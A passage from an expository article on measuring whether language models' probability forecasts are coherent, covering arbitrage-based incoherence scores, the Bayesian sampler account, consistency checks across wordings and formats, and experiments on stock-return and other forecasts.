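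The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. So the bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If z lands between −1 and 1, the bookmaker collects on one of the narrow tickets and pays out the same amount on the wide one. If z lands anywhere else, no ticket pays. The bookmaker keeps the 0.0111 difference in every case.

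The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set, if we measure the distance between two sets of probabilities by their largest difference on any single event. Here, moving each of the three answers by 0.0111, to 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, makes them coherent apart from rounding.

One half of this equivalence is easy to prove. Suppose every probability in some coherent set is within d of the model's answer. If those probabilities were the true ones, each bet would have an expected profit of at most d per unit staked, and so would the whole bundle. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so the arbitrage profit is at most d. This holds for any coherent set, so the arbitrage profit is at most the distance to the nearest one. Andrews and Sarkar prove the other half with the minimax theorem from game theory, which implies that the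 bookmaker's best bundle reaches this limit.

For the central bank answers of 0.7 and 0.5, the arbitrage profit is 0.1, so at least one answer has to move by ten percentage points for the two to be consistent. The bookmaker's bets show which answers conflict, but any of them could be wrong.

### Fifteen models, one hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days at random from August to December 2025 and picked two shares for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. The model saw each share's previous 60 daily returns but not its name, and had to answer to four decimal places. Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released shortly before the first of those days, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes in training.

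GPT-OSS-120B had an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.00005 of the profit.

That was the best result of the 15 models, which included the much newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, with an average of 0.1994. For comparison, a program that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would have an arbitrage profit of 0.25.

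| | Best model | Worst model | Pairs of models with a statistically clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | 0.0021 | 0.1994 | 101 of 105 |
| Brier score | 0.1966 | 0.2157 | 32 of 105 |

The models differed about a hundredfold in incoherence but barely in accuracy, partly because next-day returns are close to unpredictable. Someone who knew only a share's recent volatility, and assumed that returns follow a bell curve, would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events. Models have little room to improve on that score, but the unpredictability of returns doesn't prevent them from being coherent.

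More coherent models tended to be more accurate. The rankings by coherence and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. However, several models' training data ran past the forecast dates, which may have improved their Brier scores. A generally more capable model might also do better on both measures without either one causing the other.

Because the test needs no outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also test forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, whose accuracy nobody could check for years. GPT-OSS-120B's average arbitrage profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 at all three horizons, more than three times its next-day figure.

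### What makes the answers conflict

The probabilities conflicted more when questions linked several events. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 joint events about two shares, such as "A falls below −1 and B rises above 1", the average arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024. Some increase is expected, because every extra event gives the bookmaker another bet without removing any. So they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly the questions were linked. In the linked sets, some of the joint events added up exactly to one of the single events. These sets were more incoherent by 0.0010 for two shares and by 0.0021 for two days.

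Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note in which the person requesting the forecast mentioned, for example, having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent, in some cases about tenfold. Coherence fell most when the person said they were optimistic about the share, or said they didn't know but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

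A stray number makes the answers incoherent by pulling the probabilities of an event and its complement towards the same number. The answers would have stayed coherent if it had raised one probability and lowered the other equally. Suppose the note moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. An event at 0.16 rises to 0.214, while its complement at 0.84 falls only to 0.826. The two now add up to 1.04, which earns the bookmaker 0.02 per unit staked, about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's average. Someone who asked only about the event would see 0.214 and could not tell from that answer that the probabilities were incoherent.

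Relevant information didn't reliably make the answers more coherent either. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot. The answers became more coherent when the prompt gave the share of past returns that had fallen in each bin, but much less coherent when the prompt told the model to work out those shares itself and then apply its judgement. A plausible reason is that supplied figures give every session the same starting point, while a model that works out and adjusts the figures itself may do so differently in each session.

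Repeating the questions and averaging the answers made only a modest difference. GPT-OSS-120B gave exactly the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so there was little randomness to average out. Its incoherence was mostly persistent rather than random, although separating the two properly also requires varying the wording of the questions.

Asking for all 14 probabilities in one session worked best, reducing the arbitrage profit to about the level of rounding error. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing loosely related events made the incoherence worse. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently give coherent probabilities when asked for all of them together. That doesn't help someone who asks a single question, and it doesn't show which answer is honest if the model gives a different number when asked about the event alone.

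*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) treats questioning a model in separate chats and questioning it within one chat as different tests, and applies both to questions about future political, economic and social events. If a model passes in separate chats, its answers across independent conversations are consistent with a single probability distribution. Passing within one chat is weaker evidence, because the model can see its earlier answers and only has to stay consistent with them.

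Andrews and Sarkar ran all these variations on one model and one subject. The tenfold effect of an irrelevant remark might be smaller for a model that starts out less coherent, or for questions whose prompts contain no numbers to analyse.

### The earlier experiments

The first systematic tests checked a few rules of probability at a time. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. They combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the answers are coherent. One such sum is the probability of rain, plus the probability of a cold day without rain, minus the probability of rain or cold.

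The sums deviated from zero in a pattern that psychologists had already seen in people. The average was near zero when a sum had as many added probabilities as subtracted ones, and above zero when it had more added ones, as in the example above.

Zhu and Griffiths borrowed an explanation from human psychology, the Bayesian sampler. On this account, a person has coherent underlying probabilities but can't read them off directly. To judge an event with underlying probability θ, the person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior expectation centred on 0.5. The prior works like 2β extra cases, half of which contain the event. The average answer is then:

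(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1, so answers shrink towards 0.5. If the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for rain, 0.4 for cold without rain and 0.7 for rain or cold, the average answers are 0.34, 0.42 and 0.66. The first two add up to 0.76, which is 0.10 more than the third. Each term includes an extra 0.1, and these cancel only when as many terms are subtracted as added. Asking many times doesn't remove the error, because the average itself is off.

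The model also predicts how much repeated answers vary. Their variance is:

Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

This variance is zero when θ is 0 or 1 and largest when θ is 0.5, so plotting it against the average answer gives an upside-down U. With the same N and β, the standard deviation is 0.14 at θ = 0.5 and 0.08 at θ = 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths asked the four models each question five times and found this shape in all of them. The curve was lower and wider for the models with more parameters, as if those models drew more samples and relied less on the prior.

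The curve is fairly weak evidence for the sampler, because answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary regardless of what produces them. Zhu and Griffiths also acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits the responses about equally well. They prefer the sampler because training a model to predict the next word can be described as Bayesian inference. The sampler explains GPT-OSS-120B less easily, because that model's answers almost never vary. A sampler that consistent must be drawing a great many samples, which should nearly eliminate its incoherence, or relying almost entirely on its prior, which should keep all its answers close to 0.5.

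Later the same year, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, introduced the first arbitrage measure for model forecasts. Their imaginary bookmaker trades in a market that pays according to the log score. The measure is therefore the largest improvement in the total log score that some other set of reports could guarantee, which is the improvement that the dominance theorem promises. If a model gives an event p and its complement r, the measure equals:

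−2 ln( √(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r) )

For answers of 0.7 and 0.5, the logarithmic measure is 0.043. Unlike the arbitrage profit per unit staked, it counts the same error more heavily when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. The reactor answers of 0.01 for an accident and 0.97 for no accident sum to 0.98, as do answers of 0.50 and 0.48. The profit per unit staked is 0.01 for both pairs, but the logarithmic measure is 0.0055 for the reactor pair and 0.0004 for the other, so it suits an insurer better.

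Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. They used questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended, which let them compare consistency with accuracy. The table covers six of the checks. A correlation near 1 means that the forecasters with the largest violations had the worst Brier scores. The last column gives the share of tests on which o1-mini was at least as inconsistent as a forecaster that gives an event 0.5 and its complement 0.6.

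| Check | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | News questions | o1-mini failures, market and news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and complement add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58%, 52% |
| Same answer to a paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56%, 53% |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27%, 18% |
| "A and B" lies within its logical limits | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24%, 23% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41%, 66% |
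| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47%, 45% |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | not given |

The conditional probability check was the best guide to accuracy, probably because it is harder to pass by accident. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the complement and paraphrase checks and the law of total probability. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the complement check were somewhat less accurate.

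Even the combined figures are less impressive than they look, because consistency predicted accuracy only a little better than exam results did. The same forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the link between consistency and accuracy comes from better models being better at both.

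### What newer models pass and fail

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances in various states shortly before the 2020 election. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time playing someone with one participant's age, gender, education and home state.

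| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when a Trump win and a Biden win in one state should add up to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| "A and B" judged likelier than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5's near-perfect score on complements is less informative than it looks, because GPT-5 could see its earlier answers. Imannezhad and colleagues showed it its last seven answers to imitate human memory. The six questions about one candidate winning one state came first, so when GPT-5 gave its second probability for a state, whether for Trump or Biden, it could always see the first. It still broke the rule for "and" almost one time in five. Knowing that Biden won doesn't explain its advantage over people, because it made fewer errors, 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or", when the questions were about unnamed candidates in 2028.

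The two kinds of error also had a correlation of 0.97 across GPT-5's 553 runs, compared with 0.03 in people. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign of a single underlying mechanism and note a resemblance to an early theory of human judgement based on the mathematics of quantum mechanics. The correlation may have a simpler explanation. If "Trump wins Ohio and Missouri" gets a higher probability than "Trump wins Ohio", and every pair of complements adds up to 1, then "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" must get a lower probability than "Biden wins Ohio". A forecaster whose complements add up to 1 will therefore make equal numbers of both errors.

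Models find it much harder to give complementary probabilities that add up to 100% when they have to judge each side separately. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 short scenarios on topics such as exams, small businesses and exercise routines, and asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. For all 16, the average sum of the two answers differed from 100% by a statistically significant amount. It was too high for 14 models, by 4.2 to 16.6 percentage points, and too low for Claude Opus 4.6 (by 5.1 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (by 7.7 points).

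Cho and Koshiyama's score doesn't support their labels of "optimistic" for the first group and "pessimistic" for the second. The score adds a model's percentages for success and failure and subtracts 100, so swapping success and failure leaves it unchanged. A model that always gave success 90% and failure 10% would be very optimistic but score zero. The score measures whether a model tends to rate the outcome it is asked about too high or too low relative to its opposite. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave both success and failure more than 50% on average. The Bayesian sampler can't explain this, because the 0.1 it adds to both an event and its complement exactly offsets what shrinking removes, so the average answers still add up to 1.

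GPT-OSS-120B took part in both this test and the stock-return test. The 14 stock events include seven pairs of complements, and an arbitrage profit of 0.0021 means that even the worst pair's probabilities summed to within about 0.4 percentage points of 1 on average. On the everyday scenarios, the same model's sums were off by 6.3 points. The prompts differed in many ways, most notably in that the stock questions came with 60 numbers to analyse, while the scenarios had no statistics. When Cho and Koshiyama stated the probability in the scenario, as in "the acceptance rate is 25%", every model repeated it correctly and the average error was zero.

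Filbry and colleagues found a similar pattern when models updated on evidence. Without written reasoning, models broke Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. When the problem supplied the starting probabilities and the strength of the evidence, modern reasoning models applied the rule exactly. Models seem much more likely to be coherent when they can calculate the answer than when they have to form a judgement.

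Training a text predictor to be a chat assistant doesn't always make its probabilities more coherent. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after this training. It lowered the sum of the two answers in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models, whether they had started above or below 100%. Qwen3-4B's sum went from 0.4 points too high to 15.5 points too low. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism bias lowered its estimates by an average of 3.6 points, only about a third of its 10-point excess.

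Cho and Koshiyama ran two other tests on five models. In the first, the models rated "A and B" as more likely than A in 0 to 10% of cases in English. The second test strengthened the evidence for an outcome step by step, and the probability moved the wrong way in 28 to 33% of cases in English and in up to 47% for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. These reversals aren't incoherence in the strict sense. The axioms of probability don't determine whether a founder's ten years of experience should make a start-up more likely to succeed, so a bookmaker can't make a guaranteed profit from a model that doesn't raise its estimate in response.

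The law of total probability is a stricter test because it requires a general answer to agree with many specific ones. Wolf and colleagues apply it to populations in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026), a test related to the one in *Latent Coherence* (2026). They split a population into two groups, then keep splitting each group. At every level, the average of the model's subgroup estimates, weighted by size, should equal its estimate for the whole population.

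Forecasting agents, which search the web and read dozens of pages before they answer, seem to do better on simple logic. *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that develops such agents, reports that agents built on frontier models rarely fail checks on complements and implications outright. FutureSearch therefore looks for subtler conflicts. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These answers are coherent, but together they imply that if Russia invades any such country, the chance that it invades Austria is almost 90%, which is absurd.

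FutureSearch had a model review each agent's forecasts in groups and revise those that didn't make sense together. On 1,430 questions, the revisions changed forecasts by an average of 0.96 percentage points for the most consistent of nine agents and 2.04 for the least consistent. These were also the most and the least accurate agents, and the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The revisions improved all nine agents' Brier scores, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, but only four of the improvements were statistically significant.

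This measure captures more than coherence. The reviewing model needs information about Austria to identify those forecasts as odd, so the size of its corrections partly reflects how much an agent's forecasts differ from those of another capable forecaster. That difference would predict accuracy even if consistency were unrelated to accuracy. The arbitrage profit would be zero for the Russia forecasts, but it doesn't depend on anyone's views about geopolitics.

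### How a model can pass and still be wrong

A person can be perfectly coherent and still absurdly wrong, like the desert forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who assigns probability 1 to every share price rising by exactly 150%. This person's answers all come from one probability distribution, so the arbitrage profit is zero for any set of events. Asking more questions about the same shares would not reveal the problem unless the answers were compared with what the market does. If a developer used the arbitrage profit as the only training penalty, the penalty would not favor sensible forecasts over these.

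A passing result also covers only the probabilities tested, which may still conflict with the model's other probabilities. A model that gives 0.6 to a rate cut and 0.4 to no cut passes on those two questions. But it might then give 0.3 to a cut with a recession and 0.5 to a cut without one, which add up to 0.8 instead of 0.6.

Asking a model about every event isn't practical. Four bins for one day allow 14 events, but four bins on each of two days allow 16 outcomes and 65,534 events, and joint events caused GPT-OSS-120B more trouble. The stock-return test also used only one phrasing for each type of event, so even a model with an arbitrage profit of zero might have given a different probability if the same question had been worded differently.

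## Testing whether the answer survives rewording and a change of context

GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answer when Andrews and Sarkar asked a question again word for word. Consistent answers to identical wording don't establish that the model has a settled estimate.

Sampling a single wording of a question many times underestimates how much a model's answer can vary. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when researchers asked the identical question several times, although models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o, factual questions and school maths problems in seven equivalent wordings, and sampled five answers to each wording. Spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of using one wording five times, raised the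 chance of at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five right answers by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

### Building a set of wordings

To test a model's estimate for a rate cut, we ask about the same rate cut in several ways. The mildest changes affect only the opening words, so "What is the probability that the bank cuts rates before July?" becomes "How likely is it that…" or "Estimate the probability that…". We can also ask for the probability that the bank does not cut rates before July and subtract the answer from 1, change the order of the background facts, or ask the model to choose between true and false instead of giving a number.

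It is worth asking the negated question too. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), researchers asked 16 models whether using a tool in a given situation was wise. Five positive rephrasings hardly changed how cautious the models seemed. When asked instead whether it was unwise or a mistake, five models stayed just as cautious, answering yes to 75–90% of the questions. But three Qwen models and one GLM model reversed their position under all three negative wordings, so much of their apparent caution had been a preference for one answer over the other.

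The order of information in a prompt can also affect a model's estimates. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that a model's estimates stayed largely stable under ordinary paraphrasing, but not when the same evidence was placed before the definitions instead of after them.

A rewording can also change the question by accident. "Before July" and "by the end of July" give the bank different deadlines, and "a rate cut" is vaguer than "a cut in the deposit rate". For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), the researchers wrote each paraphrase by hand. Before running any model, two of them checked that the decision, the facts and the numbers were unchanged. Checking beforehand matters because someone who has seen a model answer two questions differently may be more inclined to decide that the questions differ in meaning.

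### When a wording carries information

A model can have a good reason to answer two wordings differently. Someone who asks how likely the bank is to "finally" cut rates implies that a cut is overdue, and a forecaster who knows little about the bank could reasonably raise its estimate. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore treat two wordings as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and a listener can't infer anything relevant from the speaker's choice between them. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that people often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different wordings, even after hearing the arguments on both sides.

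Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how models respond to a wording change that clearly carries information. Suppose the ground is wet and people are holding umbrellas, so it has probably rained. News of a nearby water-splashing festival should make rain less likely. Jhang gave models short scenarios like this and introduced the new fact with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The models' probabilities moved in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average, depending on the model and its settings. In 13 of 15 configurations, they moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when the fact was presented as hearsay.

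Trusting hearsay less is sensible, so a test should not count a smaller change in probability as incoherence. But in several configurations, hearsay also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often. Discounting the report would not explain these reversals unless the model took "someone said" as a hint that the report was false.

One precaution is to pick the wording by a coin toss, so that it can't reveal anything about the bank or the person asking. But the model isn't told that the choice was random, so its answer may still include an adjustment for the wording, which the person asking knows to be baseless.

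### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

Peter Potash's *Latent Coherence*, published in October 2026, combines rewording with the law of total probability. Each test item gives a model some records and asks about an event that depends on a hidden variable, such as whether a news source is careful. The model has to infer the variable from the records.

In one item, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The model learns that 30% of such claims are true, that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and that 65% of sources are careful. It also sees how often each source has been right before. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. Potash asks five questions in five separate sessions, and each has an exact answer:

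- The plant will close: 0.307
- The Gazette is careful: 0.258
- The Gazette is careless: 0.742
- The plant will close, if the Gazette is careful: 0.114
- The plant will close, if the Gazette is careless: 0.374

The last four determine the first:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.029 + 0.278 = 0.307

A model's own answers to the last four questions likewise imply a probability for the plant's closure, which Potash calls its decomposition, D. He compares D with the model's direct answer, P, on the log-odds scale:

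r = ln(P / (1 − P)) − ln(D / (1 − D))

If a model got the four components right but answered 0.35 to the direct question, its gap r would be about 0.20. On this log-odds scale, a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%, which suits an insurer worried about a reactor accident. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A single gap could come from the wording. Potash therefore asked some of the items in three wordings, using the three openings listed earlier for the rate cut. Write rᵢₖ for the gap on item i under wording k, r̄ᵢ for its average over the three wordings, and n for the number of items. He estimates the rewording noise σ and the persistent incoherence m from:

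σ² = (1/n) Σᵢ varₖ(rᵢₖ)

m² = (1/n) Σᵢ r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3

The first formula averages how much the gap varies between wordings. The second measures how far the average gap is from zero, then subtracts σ²/3, because averaging three noisy numbers leaves a third of their variance. If the result is negative, m is set to zero.

Suppose one model has gaps of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 on three wordings of an item, and another has gaps of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Both have rewording noise of 0.3. The first model's average gap is zero, so its persistent incoherence, m, is zero. The second model's average gap is 0.4, so m² = 0.4² − 0.3²/3 = 0.13 and m = 0.36. Someone who used only the first wording would have seen gaps of −0.3 and 0.1 and concluded that the second model was more coherent.

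Potash tested seven models on 90 items with this structure and measured noise on 83 comparisons, since some items allow two. All figures except token counts are in log-odds.

| Model | Average gap, one wording | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
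| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

(The average gap and the persistent incoherence use different averages and different items, so they are comparable down a column but not across a row.)

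The two best models were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap and almost the same noise, but GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, while Gemini's scatter around other values. If errors were independent across wordings, averaging twelve wordings instead of using one would reduce GLM's typical gap from about 0.54 to 0.19, but Gemini's only from 0.57 to 0.32. The intervals for the two models overlap, however, so this difference is only suggestive.

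Potash asked each wording only once, so the noise figure combines the effect of rewording with any variation he would have got by repeating one wording. His three wordings are also very similar, so a conflict that persists across them might still change under a different format or language.

### Where the conflicts appear

All seven models have little trouble with simpler checks. For every model, the probabilities of the hidden variable's possible values typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. When the item stated every number and the structure was simple, the average gap was at most 0.055. The gaps were largest when the item used words such as "usually" and asked about a claim with several linked parts. On those items, Gemini's average gap was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80, compared with 0.08 and 0.11 on questions that also used such words but asked which fault a machine had.

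A fixed correction wouldn't help much, because the direct answer is higher than the decomposed estimate on some items and lower on others. On average, Gemini's direct answers were somewhat lower than its decomposed estimates, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's were somewhat higher.

A model can answer every component question correctly and still get the overall question wrong. One item described 300 batteries from two production lines, where technicians had used slow charging mostly on the better line. Asked for the probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity. Its answers to the component questions were all correct, and they imply 0.605.

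Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, but they also differ from the others in many ways. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same item within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning didn't produce more or less coherent answers, and the correlations, which were between −0.08 and 0.13, were all compatible with zero. Filbry and colleagues found that switching reasoning on improves updating, which is consistent with this result because Potash varied only the amount of reasoning.

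The gap does help identify bad answers. Within every model, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors against the true probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. Part of this is arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap can still serve as a warning, because computing it doesn't require knowing the true probability.

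We can't tell from the gap between a model's direct answer and its decomposition (the estimate calculated from its component answers) which of the two to discard. Across all items, the decomposition was closer to the truth only 39–49% of the time, depending on the model. On items with a gap above 0.5, it was closer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku, whose errors in the component answers added up. Always trusting the decomposition would improve some of Gemini's worst answers but make many of Haiku's worse.

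### Why a perfect imitator gives two probabilities

Language models may give conflicting probabilities in different contexts partly because of how they learn. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text and is graded with the log score. This is a proper scoring rule, so the best possible model's predictions match the true frequencies in the text. Dragonevskiy proves that these frequencies can be incoherent when we read them as probabilities for a claim.

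Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. Each has a preferred style but sometimes writes in the other's, and the correlation between author and style is 0.3. The first author then uses style A in 65% of cases and style B in 35%, and the second author does the reverse. When a perfect imitator sees a question in style A, the probability that the first author is writing is:

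(0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 0.65

The model gives the claim a probability of 0.65 in style A and 0.35 in style B. A bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true from the model for 35 cents in style B, and sell it an identical ticket for 65 cents in style A. The payouts cancel whether or not the claim is true, so the bookmaker keeps 30 cents. Since this takes two tickets, the arbitrage profit is 0.15 per unit staked.

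The imitator is coherent within each style. In style A, for example, it gives the denial 0.35. More text or a larger model wouldn't remove the conflict between the styles, since 0.65 and 0.35 are already the best possible predictions. The training score doesn't compare answers across the two styles.

Dragonevskiy considers the objection that the imitator is behaving rationally, because style is evidence about who is writing and ignoring it would make the predictions worse. He accepts this for the training text. But users choose the style or language of a question freely, and their choice is not evidence about whether the claim is true. He requires answers to agree only across wordings that the model's deployer has declared equivalent in meaning. On his account, the imitator makes no error of reasoning and simulates authors well, but its users want an assistant.

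This reply seems right, and the example also supports it in another way. Neither author's opinion depended on the facts, so even in the training text, the style was evidence only about which author was writing. The 0.65 is a good estimate of what the text will assert next, and it gives bad betting odds only when someone treats it as the probability that the claim is true.

The theorem describes an ideal imitator, but developers train chat models further after pretraining. We need experiments to determine whether this mechanism explains much of the conflict in an actual model.

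### Four small models in three formats

Dragonevskiy tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, three from Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3-3B. He used 600 sets of related claims, some about fictional objects and others about capitals, ages, mountains and rivers. He asked about each claim in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. He measured the probability of the first answer token.

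He had planned to train models against a bookmaker. Before the experiment, he decided that if the median arbitrage profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model, he would consider existing models coherent enough and stop the project. It was below 0.05 for all four models. He accepted the result, then checked the same data for conflicts between the two formats whose readouts had worked.

| Model | Median profit within a format | Average profit between two formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 between formats |
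|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit above 0.25 means that the model's probabilities for the same claim differed by more than 0.5 between the two formats. This happened for about one claim in eight with the 7-billion-parameter model, although its median profit within a single format was almost zero.

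The first two columns exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a median can look good even when a minority of cases are very bad. The pooled median included checks that a model passes automatically if it answers everything with near certainty, and the two larger Qwen models answered almost everything that way. On claims paired with their negations, the smallest model's median profit was 0.47 in the Russian format, so it was plainly incoherent even within that one format.

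Dragonevskiy notes that the pattern fits his theorem but doesn't test it, since he found it after the fact. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capitals and ages, but its median profit was 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5. Authors who write in Russian and English are unlikely to disagree about the length of rivers. A simpler possible cause is that the model hadn't learned the answers and was biased towards "yes" in one format and "false" in the other, which would produce the same result. The two formats also differ in language, so the experiment can't separate the effect of language from the effect of format.

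Some apparent conflicts came from the measurement itself. In the first run, a Cyrillic letter that labelled one of the options was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", so the readout inverted answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run. In another case, a template that turned on the model's reasoning mode used up the first answer token before the answer began. Answers in the numbered-choice format barely correlated with those in the other two formats and flipped after an irrelevant opening remark.

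His filter for bad readouts excluded a question if less than half of the probability fell on valid answers. It missed all three of these errors because the probability fell on valid but wrong answers. The bets between formats detected all three. Anyone who finds a large conflict between two formats should therefore check the readout before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Earlier answers as context

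In a conversation, a model's earlier answers are also part of its context. When Filbry and colleagues questioned three models in separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of cases. One rule was that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30.

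They conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a common representation that lasts from one chat to the next. Even within one chat, the estimate may depend on which question comes first. A model that first puts the probability of a rate cut at 0.7 can then subtract to get 0.3 for no cut. If asked about no cut first, it might have given 0.5 for both, which is equally coherent.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested what happens when a model answers one multiple-choice question over and over in a single run and sees its own earlier answers. Their standard is the martingale property. If θₙ is the model's probability for an option after n answers, the average of its later probabilities over all the ways the run could continue must equal its present one:

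E[θₙ₊ₖ | first n answers] = θₙ

A forecaster can expect its estimate to change, but it should not be able to predict the direction. Suppose it gives an option a probability of 0.5 now and knows that its estimate will average 0.8 after it repeats itself a few times. Repeating itself teaches it nothing new about the question, so it has no reason to wait before changing its estimate.

Llama-3.1-8B failed this test at first, because its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by sampling a few "seed" answers from the model in the usual way and placing them in the prompt. They reduced it further by fine-tuning the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. The table gives the results for Llama on one set of common-sense questions.

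| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| Repeat, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| Repeat, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 |

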